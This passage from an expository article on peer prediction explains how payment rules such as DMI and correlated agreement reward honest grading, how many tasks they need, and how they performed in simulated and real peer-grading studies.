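| Ruth: "unsure" | 2/18 | 2/18 | 2/18 |

Each answer is equally common, so every cell would contain 2/18 if the answers were unrelated. Here, a "yes" from Ruth makes a "yes" from Karl more likely, and the same is true of "no". CA would pay honest participants 1/9 on average. But the third row is the average of the first two, so the determinant is zero. DMI therefore pays zero on average whatever the participants do, so it gives them no reason to look at the question.

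Full rank requires each of Ruth's signals to change her expectations about Karl's answers in a way that no mixture of her other signals could reproduce. The third signal does not, because when Ruth is unsure, she expects the same answers from Karl as if a coin toss had decided whether her signal was "yes" or "no".

An answer that somebody never uses has the same effect. One of the three graders in the clustering example gave only 1s and 5s. His columns for 2, 3 and 4 are empty, so anyone paired with him earns nothing on average, even though his grades contain useful information. An organiser could merge the five grades into two before calculating the payments, but graders would then have no reason to distinguish between the merged grades.

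Payments can also become very small without reaching zero. For the invented table of five grades with a positive band around the diagonal, the determinant is about −2.9 × 10⁻⁷. For graders who always agree and use every grade equally often, it is 0.2⁵, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. DMI squares these numbers, so on average the graders in the example earn less than a millionth of what graders who always agree earn. Under CA, they would earn 0.32, and graders who always agree would earn 0.80. The instructor can multiply all the DMI payments by a large constant, but that also magnifies the random variation in each payment.

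Both participants must also have the same number of possible answers, since only a square table has a determinant. If Ruth rates restaurants from one to five stars and Karl gives a thumbs up or down, the mechanism cannot pay either of them. The same paper proves that no other formula with these guarantees and a fixed number of tasks could pay Ruth a nonzero amount on average. It also proves that 2n tasks is the minimum when both participants have the same number of possible answers.

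DMI also doesn't prevent students from grading by page count. If half the essays are long and both students pass every long essay and fail the rest, they earn 1 on average under the scaled rule, compared with 0.152 for honest grading.

### Measuring information by volume

A further weakness concerns effort. Kong (2021), in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks*, describes a worker who judges whether products are good or bad and can choose between two ways of working:

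| | Quick method | Careful method |
|---|---|---|
| Bad products judged correctly | 100% | 80% |
| Good products judged correctly | 60% | 80% |
| Cost to the worker | 1 | 10 |
| Value to the organiser | 15 | 50 |

The determinant is 1 × 0.6 − 0 × 0.4 = 0.6 for the quick method and 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the careful one. DMI pays the same for both, so the worker chooses the quick method, even though the organiser would be better off covering the cost of the careful one.

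Kong's solution is a family of measures called volume mutual information. Kong measures how informative Ruth's signal is by the volume of the set of all joint distributions she could produce by garbling it while Karl's reports stay fixed. If Ruth garbles her signal once, every distribution she can produce by garbling it again was already in the original set. The volume therefore cannot increase, so the data processing inequality holds.

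With two answers, the set is a parallelogram. Its corners correspond to honest reporting, swapping the labels, always reporting "pass" and always reporting "fail". Its area is proportional to the absolute value of the determinant, so DMI is a special case. With n answers, the volume is proportional to the absolute determinant raised to the power n − 1.

The data processing inequality still holds if some parts of the set count more than others, so the organiser can choose a weighting that favours one kind of accuracy. If the weight is a polynomial in the joint probabilities, the organiser can construct an unbiased payment from a fixed number of tasks. One of Kong's examples, the mountain, gives the most weight to reports that resemble coin tosses. It needs eight yes/no tasks instead of four, and it penalises errors more when they all fall on one kind of product.

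The mountain weighting doesn't change the payments much in the example. If half the products are good and the peer is always right, it pays about 9% more for the careful method than for the quick one. For this difference to cover the careful method's extra cost of 9, the careful worker would have to earn more than 110, over twice what the work is worth to the organiser.

Kong therefore puts almost all the weight near a target distribution whose quality is just below what the organiser wants. As the weight becomes more concentrated, the payment approaches a fixed amount for workers who reach the target and zero for everyone else. The organiser can then get careful work by paying little more than the workers' cost of effort. With two possible answers, the three increasingly concentrated versions that Kong plots would need 36, 96 and 196 tasks.

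To choose the target, the organiser must know roughly how common good products are and how much effort each method takes. A wrong guess can weaken the incentive to work carefully, but honesty remains a dominant strategy. None of these weightings helps with answers like those in the "yes", "no" and "unsure" example, because when P lacks full rank the set is flat and so has no volume.

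## What is the smallest number of tasks that can work without learning?

DMI needs four tasks for a question with two answers and ten for grades from one to five. There are infinitely many possible payment formulas, so the proofs that rule out any that need fewer tasks rely on a property that all formulas share: the number of tasks limits how complicated the average payment can be.

### Every average payment is a polynomial

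Any payment rule the instructor writes for T essays assigns an amount to every possible sequence of T pairs of reports. The essays are independent, so if Ruth and Karl are honest, the probability of any one sequence is a product of T entries of P. The expected payment is the sum, over all sequences, of the amount times this probability. It is therefore a polynomial in the entries of P with degree at most T, meaning that no term multiplies more than T entries together.

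Conversely, the instructor can make the average payment equal any polynomial in the four probabilities in the pass/fail table, labeled a, b, c and d in reading order. To pay ad on average, the instructor pays 1 if both students pass the first essay and both fail the second, and nothing otherwise. Any term with k factors takes k tasks in the same way, and the instructor can add up such payments to get the full polynomial.

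Shannon mutual information is not a polynomial. If two graders always agree and pass a share p of the essays, it equals −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Its slope grows without limit as p approaches zero. The average slope is about 8 between 0 and one in a thousand, and about 15 between 0 and one in a million. A polynomial's slope stays bounded for probabilities between 0 and 1, so no rule with a fixed number of tasks can pay exactly the Shannon mutual information.

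CA's expected payment for honesty is half the sum of the absolute values of the Delta entries. This is not a polynomial either, because an absolute value has a kink at zero. If the designer already knows the signs of the entries, the absolute values are unnecessary and the expected payment is a polynomial of degree two, which is why CA with known signs can work with two tasks.

### Two answers

Suppose that, for every P, a rule for "pass" or "fail" must not let Ruth raise the average payment by garbling her signal, and must pay zero on average for independent reports. Honest reports then earn at least zero on average, because Ruth could always average zero by ignoring the essays.

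Let G be the expected payment. The four probabilities add up to 1, so one can multiply any shorter terms by a + b + c + d until every term has exactly T factors. The rest of the proof takes three steps:

1. Reports are independent exactly when ad = bc, so G is zero whenever a = bc/d. A polynomial in x that is zero at x = 3 has the factor x − 3. In the same way, G has the factor ad − bc, so G = (ad − bc) · q for some polynomial q.
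2. If a rises slightly above bc/d, the factor ad − bc becomes positive, and if a falls slightly below, it becomes negative. G is never negative, so q must change sign at the same place or be zero there. Since q cannot jump, it is zero whenever ad = bc.
3. The first step therefore applies to q as well, and G contains the factor (ad − bc)².

This squared determinant has degree four. With three tasks or fewer, G can only be zero, so participants have no reason to read the essays. The Dasgupta-Ghosh rule needs fewer tasks because its expected payment, 2(ad − bc), contains the determinant only once, but this is also why the payment becomes negative when tastes are opposed.

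Aznag and colleagues proved this result using David Hilbert's theorem about polynomials with shared zeros. They state the result for any number of answers, but their printed proof covers only two. A later theorem by Kong covers the rest.

With four tasks, the squared determinant can only be multiplied by a constant, so DMI is the only possible rule apart from its scale. With five tasks, the factor could be a weighted sum of a, b, c and d. But swapping Ruth's labels cannot change the average payment, because neither the swap nor its reversal can raise it. If the same is true of Karl's labels, all four weights must be equal. The factor is then a constant again, and the fifth task allows no new measure.

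That last step requires that Karl cannot gain by garbling either. If the instructor paid Ruth by a separate rule, the extra factor could be 1 plus Karl's pass rate, which Ruth cannot influence.

From six tasks on, Aznag and colleagues found that other rules exist even when neither student may gain. In their example, the instructor computes the DMI payment from four essays and multiplies it by a number computed from the other two. This number starts at 1. It rises by 1 if Ruth gave both essays the same mark and falls by 1 if she did not, and Karl's marks change it in the same way. Its average is

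1 + (Ruth's pass rate − her fail rate)² + (Karl's pass rate − his fail rate)².

The rule pays more than DMI when most essays deserve the same mark. For two graders who always agree and pass 90% of essays, the average payment rises from 0.13 under DMI to 0.30. If they pass half the essays instead, it is 1 under both rules. Ruth could raise the multiplier by giving one mark more often than the other, but she would lose more because the determinant would shrink. For example, if she and Karl would otherwise always agree and pass half the essays, passing a fifth of the essays she thinks should fail lowers her average payment from 1 to 0.67.

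### An answer that nobody uses

Kong's *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* extended the lower bound to any number of answers. The central step shows that honest reports must earn zero on average whenever one of Ruth's possible answers never occurs, for example if she can answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" but never says "unsure".

1. Ruth could pick a small fraction of her "yes" reports at random and change them to "unsure". The two answers would then carry the same information, and she could undo the change by merging them. Neither step can raise the average payment, so the payment stays the same.
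2. Compare this with a slightly different information structure, in which "unsure" is a little more common when Karl says "yes", and Ruth's "yes" is correspondingly less common. Merging the two answers would give back the original reports, so the new payment is at least as high. The same holds if "unsure" becomes a little less common instead. The payment is therefore at a minimum before the shift, and a polynomial has slope zero at such a minimum.
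3. This is true however small the fraction in the first step is. The slope of a polynomial cannot jump, so it is also zero when Ruth never says "unsure". A tiny transfer of probability from "yes" to "unsure" then has no first-order effect on the payment, and nor does one from "no" to "unsure". It follows that a tiny transfer from "no" to "yes" has none either.
4. Now turn all of Ruth's "no" reports into "yes", a little at a time. The payment never changes along the way. At the end she always says "yes", so the reports are independent and the payment is zero. It must have been zero from the start.

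The third step does not hold for Shannon mutual information, whose slope is zero for every fraction above zero but jumps to a positive value when the answer disappears completely.

The result also applies when Ruth uses an answer that adds no information. In the earlier "yes", "no" and "unsure" example, her row for "unsure" was the average of the other two. Someone who only thinks "yes" or "no" could produce the same reports by replacing a random third of their answers with "unsure". That person would earn zero by reporting honestly and cannot earn more by replacing answers at random, so Ruth earns zero too. DMI pays zero in this example, and so must any other rule that meets the same conditions.

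The rest of the proof resembles the one for two answers. If both participants have n possible answers, the expected payment must contain the squared determinant, which has degree 2n. So at least 2n tasks are necessary, and 2n are enough because DMI works with that many. With exactly 2n tasks, DMI is again the only mechanism that works, except that its payments can be scaled.

With more tasks, many payment rules work. Kong showed that starting with any polynomial that does not change when Ruth's answers change places, adding a large enough constant, and multiplying by the squared determinant produces a rule that always gives Ruth the right incentives. But all of these rules pay nothing when P lacks full rank.

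Kong had substantial help from the language model GPT-5.5 with the proofs about the squared determinant. A computer has checked the main theorems in the proof language Lean.

### Five stars against a thumb

Unused answers are also why unequal answer sets cause trouble. In the earlier case, Ruth gives one to five stars and Karl gives a thumbs up or down. Ruth's reports would be most informative if they revealed Karl's answer every time, for example if she gave five stars whenever he gave a thumbs up and one star whenever he gave a thumbs down. But she would then never use her other three ratings, so she would earn zero on average.

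Every other relation between their ratings is a garbling of this one. Ruth could imitate any of them by looking at Karl's answer and drawing a star rating with the probabilities that relation gives for his answer. Garbling cannot raise her payment above zero, and honest reports never earn less than zero, so she earns zero whatever the relation is. Kong's proof works for any smooth payment function, not just polynomials.

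Karl can still earn a positive expected payment whenever his answers are related to the star ratings at all. For each pair of star ratings, the organiser considers the two-by-two table of those ratings against Karl's two answers. The expected payment is the sum of the squared determinants of these tables. Karl cannot raise it by garbling his answers, and the organiser can implement it with four tasks.

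To pay Ruth, the organiser would have to merge some of her ratings or compare her with somebody who has at least five possible answers.

### What the bounds assume

The lower bound of 2n tasks and the result about unequal answer sets rest on several conditions. Dropping some of them helps the organiser a lot:

| Condition dropped | What becomes possible | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Independent reports earn zero | Nothing useful | None |
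| Garbling never pays, whatever its form | Four tasks for any answer sets | Merging answers may pay |
| The number of tasks is fixed | At most three tasks on average | No upper limit on the number for one participant |
| The rule works for every P | Two tasks for any number of answers | The organiser must know the signs |
| The guarantee is exact | Payment for any relation, by learning it | Many tasks, and small gains from lying |

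The first row is the least obvious. Kong showed that without the requirement of zero pay, Ruth's expected payment splits into two parts. One depends only on how often Karl gives each answer, and the other has the same bounds as before. With fewer than 2n tasks, only the first part is left. Ruth cannot influence it, so it gives her no reason to work or to be honest.

### Four tasks if nobody merges answers

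Suppose the organiser is worried only about participants who ignore their signals or relabel their answers. Kong gives a payment for this case that uses four tasks, however many answers each participant has. If Ruth's reports on tasks 1 and 2 differ, both participants receive nothing. If they are the same, the organiser adds up three amounts:

- +1 if Karl's reports on tasks 1 and 2 match
- −2 if his reports on tasks 1 and 3 match
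- +1 if his reports on tasks 3 and 4 match

The average is the sum of the squared entries of the Delta matrix. To see this, expand one squared entry:

(P(i, j) − P(i)P(j))² = P(i, j)² − 2 · P(i, j)P(i)P(j) + P(i)²P(j)².

Summed over all answers, each term on the right is the joint probability of one of the three matches and Ruth's match on tasks 1 and 2. The average is 4 × 0.0975², or 0.038, for the original pass/fail table, and 1/81 for the "yes", "no" and "unsure" example, where DMI pays nothing. The average is positive for every P in which the signals are related, even if the two answer sets have different sizes.

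The guarantee also covers mixtures, such as a participant who decides at random on each task whether to swap labels or to guess. With two answers every consistent strategy is such a mixture, and the payment is proportional to DMI. With three answers the guarantee no longer covers merging, and Kong gives an example where merging pays. In the table below, the labels are an addition:

| | Karl: thumbs up | Karl: thumbs down |
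|---|---|---|
| Ruth: "great" | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Ruth: "good" | 3/12 | 1/12 |
| Ruth: "poor" | 0 | 4/12 |

Every combination would have probability 2/12 if the answers were unrelated. The Delta entries are therefore ±1/12 for "great" and "good" and ±2/12 for "poor", and their squares add up to 1/12. If Ruth reports "great" in place of every "good", the merged answer has entries of ±2/12, and the sum of squares rises to 1/9. It rises because adding two entries with the same sign and then squaring gives a larger result than squaring each one and then adding.

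The photographs of apes, monkeys and leopards show the same problem. Honest reports earn 0.045, but if Karl is honest and Ruth writes "ape" for every monkey, she earns 0.059. Honesty therefore isn't an equilibrium once merging is allowed, although it was one under plain agreement. Merging neighbouring answers also saves effort, so an organiser using an ordered scale would have little reason to assume that participants won't do it.

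### Stopping early

The bounds also assume that the organiser fixes the number of tasks in advance. Suppose instead that Ruth and Karl mark one essay at a time, and the instructor sees each pair of reports before assigning the next essay. Under the four-essay payment table for DMI, the instructor sometimes knows the payment after three essays. If both students give the first three essays a pass, the payment will be zero whatever they report for the fourth, so the instructor can stop. Aznag and colleagues call this a stop-short estimator.

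The mechanism needs at most 3.75 essays on average. The worst case is two graders who always agree and pass half the essays, because three quarters of the time their payment can't be determined until the fourth essay. Ruth and Karl, who sometimes disagree, need 3.58 on average.

The instructor can also use the saving to make payments steadier. Aznag and colleagues run the four-task version with probability 3/4 and a five-task version with probability 1/4, and stop early in both. The expected payment stays the same, but the actual payment varies less because five tasks give a more precise estimate than four. For Ruth and Karl, the standard deviation falls from 0.85 to 0.79.

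This mix needs up to 4.03 tasks on average, slightly more than the limit of four given in their proof. The proof takes 4.75 tasks as the worst case for the five-task version, but their payment formula gives 4.875. This is because, when graders always agree, the instructor can stop after four essays only if all four got the same mark.

### Waiting for an answer to come up again

A variable number of tasks also allows measures of dependence that cannot be estimated from any fixed number. One such measure is how much Ruth's report helps to predict Karl's under the quadratic scoring rule. It equals the probability that Karl gives the same answer on two tasks where Ruth's answers match, minus the probability that he gives the same answer on any two tasks. For the pass/fail table this is 0.582 − 0.505 = 0.077.

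The first of these probabilities depends on Karl's answers given each answer of Ruth's, so its formula divides by how often Ruth gives that answer. A polynomial cannot do this. Aznag and colleagues proved that no measure built on a scoring rule in this way has an exact version with a fixed number of tasks, unless it is always zero. Their collision estimator replaces the division with waiting:

1. Ruth and Karl do one task.
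2. They continue until Ruth repeats her first answer.
3. The organiser pays Ruth 1 if Karl's first and last answers match, and subtracts 1 if his first two answers match.

On average, this takes one more task than the number of different answers Ruth uses, so three for "pass" or "fail" and six for five grades. A faster version needs at most three on average, however many answers there are. Ruth and Karl first do two tasks. If Karl gives the same answer twice but Ruth doesn't, they stop and the organiser charges Ruth 1. If Karl's answers differ, they stop and the organiser pays her nothing. If both repeat their answers, they continue until Ruth gives hers again, and she receives the number of extra tasks minus 1. An answer with probability r takes 1/r further tasks to come up on average, so counting the tasks replaces the division. With the original pass/fail table, this version needs 2.58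 essays on average.

Both versions can pay Ruth for star ratings when Karl gives only a thumbs up or down, and both pay 1/27 on average in the "yes", "no" and "unsure" example. Ruth's expected payment is strictly lower if she garbles her reports in any way that makes them less useful for predicting Karl's. The measure does not protect against garbling by Karl, so the organiser has to pay him by a separate rule with the roles exchanged.

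These guarantees depend heavily on the assumption that participants use consistent strategies. Under the faster version, once both participants have repeated their answers, Ruth knows that her pay rises with every further task until she gives that answer again. Aznag and colleagues point out that she can avoid giving it for as long as she is willing to keep working.

The slower version has a subtler problem. In the first example of peer prediction, a buyer whose first experience is bad should expect to earn slightly more by calling that product good and reporting honestly afterwards. The last product will then be one she liked, and her peer's opinion of it will match his opinion of the first with probability 0.515. If she is honest about the first product too, the last will be another bad one, and the probability will be 0.503. She gains by treating the first product differently from the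 others, which a consistent strategy does not allow.

The average number of tasks is also easy to manipulate. An organiser could ask for one task, stop there nine times out of ten with no payment, and otherwise run DMI and pay ten times the usual amount. The expected payment stays the same, and with two possible answers the average number of tasks is 1.3. Aznag and colleagues note that an organiser can bring any rule's average as close to one task as they like in this way, but that payments then become rarer and larger. A lower average therefore doesn't make one rule better than another unless the variation in payments is comparable.

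### Knowing something about P

The remaining condition is that the rule must work for every P. Zheng and colleagues studied what a designer must know to drop this condition. They represent the designer's knowledge as a set of information structures, any of which might be the true one, and ask when a single rule can make honesty strictly the best reply to honesty under all of them. Their full answer covers scoring mechanisms, which pay for each of a participant's reports separately. CA is a scoring mechanism, but DMI is not, because it multiplies results from different tasks.

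With two answers, Ruth's belief about Karl's report is a single number, the probability that he passes the essay. Her expected payment for each report is a linear function of that probability, and two straight lines cross at most once. So if each report has the higher expected payment for some beliefs, there is a threshold above which she prefers one report and below which she prefers the other. The payment rule works if this threshold always lies between her belief after judging an essay a pass and her belief after judging it a fail.

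With one task, the threshold is a fixed number. Under plain agreement it is 0.5, which lies between Ruth's beliefs of 0.33 and 0.73 but not between the buyer's beliefs of 0.54 and 0.71. With a second task, the threshold can match Karl's overall pass rate, because that is the probability that he reports a "pass" on that task. The pass rate always lies between Ruth's two beliefs, so two tasks are enough if the designer knows that tastes are shared. If tastes might be opposed, a belief above the pass rate could result from either judgement, so no threshold works.

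With more answers, a belief is a list of probabilities, and a partition of the space of beliefs takes the place of the threshold. Each possible report has its own cell, the region where that report pays best, and the boundaries between cells are flat. Mathematicians call such a partition a power diagram. Zheng and colleagues proved that a scoring mechanism with T tasks exists exactly when two conditions hold:

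- For any given frequencies of Karl's answers, some power diagram puts the beliefs that could follow each of Ruth's signals into that signal's own cell.
- The numbers that define the diagram are averages of amounts that the organiser can compute from Karl's reports on the other T − 1 tasks.

The proof also gives the payment rule, which is CA with two tasks if the designer knows the signs of the Delta matrix and no two rows or columns of the sign table are the same. For five grades, knowing the signs reduces the number of tasks from ten to two. But the guarantee is weaker than DMI's, because honesty is sure to be the best reply only when the other participants are honest.

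An organiser who knows less may need more tasks. Suppose the organiser knows only that the peer truth serum's self-predicting condition holds, so Ruth's own answer has the highest ratio of probability to overall frequency. A payment rule with a fixed number of tasks cannot divide by a frequency, but multiplying each answer's probability by the frequencies of all the other answers gives the same ranking. The organiser can do this by paying Ruth when she and Karl agree on one task and his reports on n − 1 further tasks include each of the other answers exactly once. This rule needs n tasks, and the organiser doesn't have to estimate any frequencies. With the invented table for grades from one to five, honest graders would be paid for about one batch in 65.

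## Are a handful of tasks enough in practice?

DMI's guarantee applies to a participant's average payment over many possible batches of tasks. A student may mark only a few batches in a whole course, so her payments may have little to do with how carefully she worked. The minimum number of tasks is enough for the guarantee to hold, but many more are needed for a payment to reliably reflect effort.

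### How rarely DMI pays

With the minimum of 2n tasks, each of DMI's two groups contains exactly n tasks. If either participant repeats an answer within a group, they must leave out another, so the table of reports has an empty row or column and its determinant is zero. The payment for a batch is therefore nonzero only if both participants use every possible answer exactly once in each group.

This is unlikely even for two graders who always agree and use every answer equally often. There are nⁿ equally likely sequences of answers for a group, and n! of them contain every answer once. The probability that both groups do is

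(n!/nⁿ)².

For two answers this is 1/4, a case that Frongillo also works out. For five it is about 0.0015, or one batch in 678.

A student who ignores the essays averages zero, so the honest average has to cover the cost of reading. Suppose reading an essay takes effort that a student values at $0.50, and the instructor scales the payments so that these perfect graders just break even:

| Possible answers | Essays | Chance of any payment | Payment when there is one | Average | Standard deviation |
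|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 25% | $8 | $2 | $3.46 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.9% | $61 | $3 | $13 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.88% | $455 | $4 | $42 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.15% | $3,391 | $5 | $130 |

Aznag and colleagues recommend averaging over all ways of grouping the essays, which makes the payments less extreme. With five possible grades, perfect graders are then paid $431 whenever each grade comes up exactly twice among the ten essays, which happens in 1.2% of batches.

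Graders who sometimes disagree do far worse. For the invented table of five grades with a positive band around the diagonal, Kong's original formula gives a nonzero payment in about one batch in 209,000. Nearly half of those payments are negative, because the average is so close to zero. To raise the average to $5, the instructor would have to make each nonzero payment about plus or minus $4 billion.

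### How fast the payments become reliable

With two possible answers, the instructor can use more than four essays and apply the formula that does not depend on their order. Aznag and colleagues derive its exact variance for any number of essays, T. The variance generally falls in proportion to 1/T, so the standard deviation falls in proportion to 1/√T. They also find that the variance falls in proportion to 1/T² when both students pass half the essays and either always agree or always disagree, and when both toss coins. Their formula gives the same faster rate for any other unrelated reports, so payments to students who ignore the essays soon settle near zero as T grows.

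The table below applies the formula to Ruth and Karl when both are honest, using their original pass/fail judgements. It shows the standard deviation of the payment divided by its average. The last column gives the same ratio for the rule that pays for agreement minus chance agreement, averaged over all choices of bonus and penalty essays.

| Essays | DMI | Agreement minus chance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
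| 10 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

With four essays, the payment is very weak evidence of whether Ruth did the work. Suppose Karl and Ruth are both honest, and the instructor compares Ruth's payment with that of another student who answers by tossing coins. The two payments are equal about 74% of the time. Ruth's is larger 16% of the time and smaller 10% of the time.

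DMI needs about four times as many essays as the agreement rule to be equally reliable, because it pays in proportion to the square of the relation. If an estimate is 10% too high, its square is about 20% too high. Squaring therefore doubles the relative error, and halving that error takes four times as many essays. The gap is even wider with very few essays.

The agreement rule has an advantage over DMI because it assumes that tastes are shared. But an instructor can learn whether they are, at 95% confidence, from only about 15 essays, whereas DMI needs about 26 before the standard deviation of its payment falls to the size of the average payment. An instructor with enough essays for DMI to pay at all reliably could therefore have learned from them whether tastes are shared. DMI still offers an exact guarantee, while an instructor who relies on the essays has a small chance of drawing the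 wrong conclusion.

Payments also vary less when the instructor uses all the essays together. If Ruth and Karl mark 100 essays in 25 batches of four, the standard deviation of their average payment is 0.17. Putting all 100 into one formula reduces this to 0.07, because the formula compares every essay with every other one.

### Trading tasks for variance

The organiser can also cut the average number of tasks by usually stopping after one task without paying, and paying more the rest of the time. Suppose a mechanism uses k tasks on average and pays a random amount R. If the organiser runs it with probability α and then pays R/α, the average number of tasks falls to

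1 + α(k − 1),

and, as Aznag and colleagues show, the variance of the payment rises to

Var(R) + ((1 − α)/α) · E[R²],

where E[R²] is the average of the squared payment. As α approaches zero, the second term grows without limit.

For Ruth and Karl under the four-essay version of DMI, the average payment is always 0.152:

| α | Average number of essays | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.85 |
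| 0.1 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 8.7 |

Aznag and colleagues suggest comparing mechanisms by their variance at the same average number of tasks, but they leave open whether this is the right standard. By that standard, DMI with five possible answers resembles a mechanism that has already been scaled down. It needs only ten tasks partly because it rarely pays.

### Grading the graders

An instructor who turns payments into course credit needs more than payments that are correct on average. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021) write in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* that an 80% chance of an A and a 20% chance of an F is not the same as a B. They define a mechanism's measurement integrity as its ability to pay people according to the quality of their actual reports, and they tested it on simulated and real peer grading.

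Each simulated course had 500 students and between one and fifteen assignments. Every student marked four other students' submissions per assignment, on a scale from 0 to 10. The students differed in how harshly they graded and how much effort they put in. At first, all of them reported honestly. Burrell and Schoenebeck simulated 50 semesters for each number of assignments, and compared each student's total payment with the squared differences between the student's grades and the true ones.

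DMI is missing from the main comparison because it would have paid everybody zero. With eleven possible scores, it needs two students to mark at least 22 of the same submissions. A student in the simulation marks only 60 in the longest semester, and shares few of them with any one peer. Even if two perfect graders shared 22 submissions and used all eleven scores equally often, DMI would pay them for only about one such batch in 51 million. Burrell and Schoenebeck also tried DMI in a modified setting, and report that it did not measure quality particularly well there.

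The mechanisms in the comparison were:

- a simple baseline that penalises the squared distance between a student's grade and the average of the four grades for that submission
- output agreement
- the peer truth serum
- the pairing mechanism with four different measures of dependence, one of which makes it equivalent to CA
- versions of the baseline and the pairing mechanism that first fit a statistical model of each student's bias and reliability

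The baseline ranked students best, both with and without the statistical model. As the number of assignments grew, its payments came to track the squared errors almost perfectly. Most of the peer prediction mechanisms did poorly by comparison, including the pairing mechanisms that learned by counting pairs of reports. These mechanisms had too little data to estimate a separate relation for each pair of students, so they had to treat all students as alike.

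Fitting the statistical model helped a great deal. The model has only two unknown numbers per student, a bias and a reliability, and from these the instructor can calculate how any two students' grades should be related. With this model, the pairing mechanisms based on Shannon mutual information and squared Hellinger distance mostly ranked students better than output agreement did. The model deliberately differed from the process that generated the grades, to keep the test realistic. For example, it assumed that scores followed bell curves, while the simulated scores were whole numbers.

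The real data came from four semesters of an algorithms course at Northwestern University, with 10,857 peer grades of 2,037 submissions. The results were noisier, but the same five mechanisms performed best: the two baselines, the two pairing mechanisms with the statistical model, and output agreement. The last three were too close to rank reliably. The "true" grades came partly from instructors and partly from an algorithm that used the peer grades, which may have favoured mechanisms that compare students with a consensus.

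The mechanisms ranked differently when students were strategic. Burrell and Schoenebeck had 10 to 90 students in a class of 100 follow a dishonest strategy, then measured how many places one honest student would gain by joining them. Under the baseline, students could gain by hedging, or reporting a grade halfway between their own impression and the usual score. Giving every submission a 10 also helped when most of the class did it. Under the pairing mechanism with Shannon mutual information and the statistical model, the average gain was essentially never positive for any of the six strategies they tried.

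The best rule overall did learn, but only a few numbers per student within an assumed model. The rules that learned nothing were either easy to exploit, like plain agreement, or unusable with so few shared tasks, like DMI. The test covered only simple strategies, so the results do not rule out that students could find a better one.

### When participants don't value money linearly

Most of the theory assumes that a participant who receives twice the score is twice as well off. This is not true of a student who only cares whether her total is high enough for an A, or a worker who gets a bonus for scoring above some threshold. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* proposes a stronger guarantee for such people. If the other participant is honest, then for every possible threshold, honesty must give at least as high a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Equivalently, honesty must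 be best for everyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, however they value the difference.

DMI fails this test. In the four-essay version, honest Ruth and Karl receive a negative payment in 6.5% of batches. If Ruth passes every essay without reading it, she always receives zero. Her average payment is lower than if she were honest, but a student who badly wants to avoid a negative payment would choose this strategy.

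The peer truth serum fails for the opposite reason. It pays the most for a match on the rarest answer, which is "fail" in the original example. Ruth matches Karl on "fail" 30% of the time if she is honest and 45% of the time if she grades every essay "fail", so a student who needs the highest payment would grade every essay "fail".

A lottery can repair any mechanism whose scores have a known minimum and maximum. The organiser rescales the score to a probability, from 0 for the lowest possible score to 1 for the highest, and the participant wins a fixed prize with that probability. With only two outcomes, everyone wants the highest chance of winning, which means wanting the highest average score. Miller and colleagues had already suggested this for people who dislike risk.

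The lottery makes luck a large part of who gets paid. If the instructor applies it to four-essay DMI, a student who ignores the essays has a 33.3% chance of winning, and honest Ruth has a 37.1% chance. The prize must be about $53 for that difference to be worth $2 of effort, so students who do no work receive about $17.50 on average.

With more essays, the organiser can divide them into small groups, hold a separate lottery for each and average the results, which recovers part of what the lottery loses. The authors measure the loss by a mechanism's sensitivity, which is the rate at which the average score rises with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation. Effort is the share of tasks on which the participant does the work instead of guessing. They cite earlier work linking higher sensitivity to higher measurement integrity.

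### Enforced agreement

The same paper introduces enforced agreement, a mechanism that needs no lottery and applies to tasks with two possible answers. It pays for plain agreement, but first makes each answer appear a fixed number of times in the participant's reports. Suppose the instructor requires five passes and five fails among ten essays. If Ruth passes eight, the instructor picks three of those eight at random and changes them to fails, then counts how often the result agrees with Karl's reports.

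This removes the incentive to overuse the common answer. If the buyer from the first example always reported a good experience, she would still end up with the required number of bad reports, but on randomly chosen products. She does better by reporting honestly, so that the bad reports fall on products she disliked.

Enforced agreement meets the stronger guarantee if there are two possible answers and participants' answers are positively correlated. The organiser therefore has to know whether tastes are shared or opposed, which DMI does not require. With three or more possible answers, enforced agreement can still make honesty best on average, but no longer meets the stronger guarantee.

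The table below gives sensitivities calculated for Ruth and Karl when there are 100 essays and Ruth reads them all. The last three rules use lotteries, which are on single essays for the peer truth serum, pairs for CA and groups of four for DMI.

| Rule | Sensitivity | What the stronger guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 4.3 | Each answer makes the same answer the peer's most likely one |
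| Enforced agreement, 55 passes | 3.8 | Two positively correlated answers |
| Enforced agreement, 50 passes | 3.6 | Two positively correlated answers |
| Peer truth serum | 3.7 | Self-predicting answers |
| CA | 1.4 | Known signs |
| DMI | 0.8 | Nothing about the signs |

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* reports the same general order for the first four mechanisms in its own experiments with two answers. Requiring equal numbers of both answers, which takes no knowledge of how common each one is, beat the other mechanisms with the stronger guarantee in most settings, though it falls slightly behind the peer truth serum here. With more than two answers, the peer truth serum with lotteries was the most sensitive. In the table, each weaker assumption about the answers comes with a lower sensitivity, and DMI, which assumes the least, has the lowest.

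### Impressions near the pass mark

DMI's guarantee also assumes that Ruth's private judgement is just "pass" or "fail". Frongillo and colleagues replaced this with a finer impression and found that DMI then has much the same difficulty as the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule, in that graders may not want to use the pass mark the instructor announced.

In their earlier example, where quality and error both have a variance of 1, suppose the instructor announces a pass mark of 1 and Karl uses it. Ruth's expected payment under DMI is highest if she sets her own pass mark at about 0.27, the impression at which Karl is as likely to pass the essay as he is to pass one chosen at random. Using this mark instead of 1 raises her expected payment by about 34%. The pass mark then drifts down to 0, as it does under the Dasgupta-Ghosh rule.

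This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which implies that Ruth cannot gain by distorting the marks "above 1" and "below 1". But when she moves the pass mark to 0.27, she uses information that those two marks don't contain.

Plain agreement works less well. If the instructor announces a pass mark of 0.1, a grader whose impression is 0.11 thinks that a peer will pass the essay with probability 0.48, so she fails it. This raises the effective pass mark, which gives the next grader the same reason to raise it further, until everyone fails everything. Under DMI, the graders at least end up with an informative pass mark, but the instructor can't choose it.

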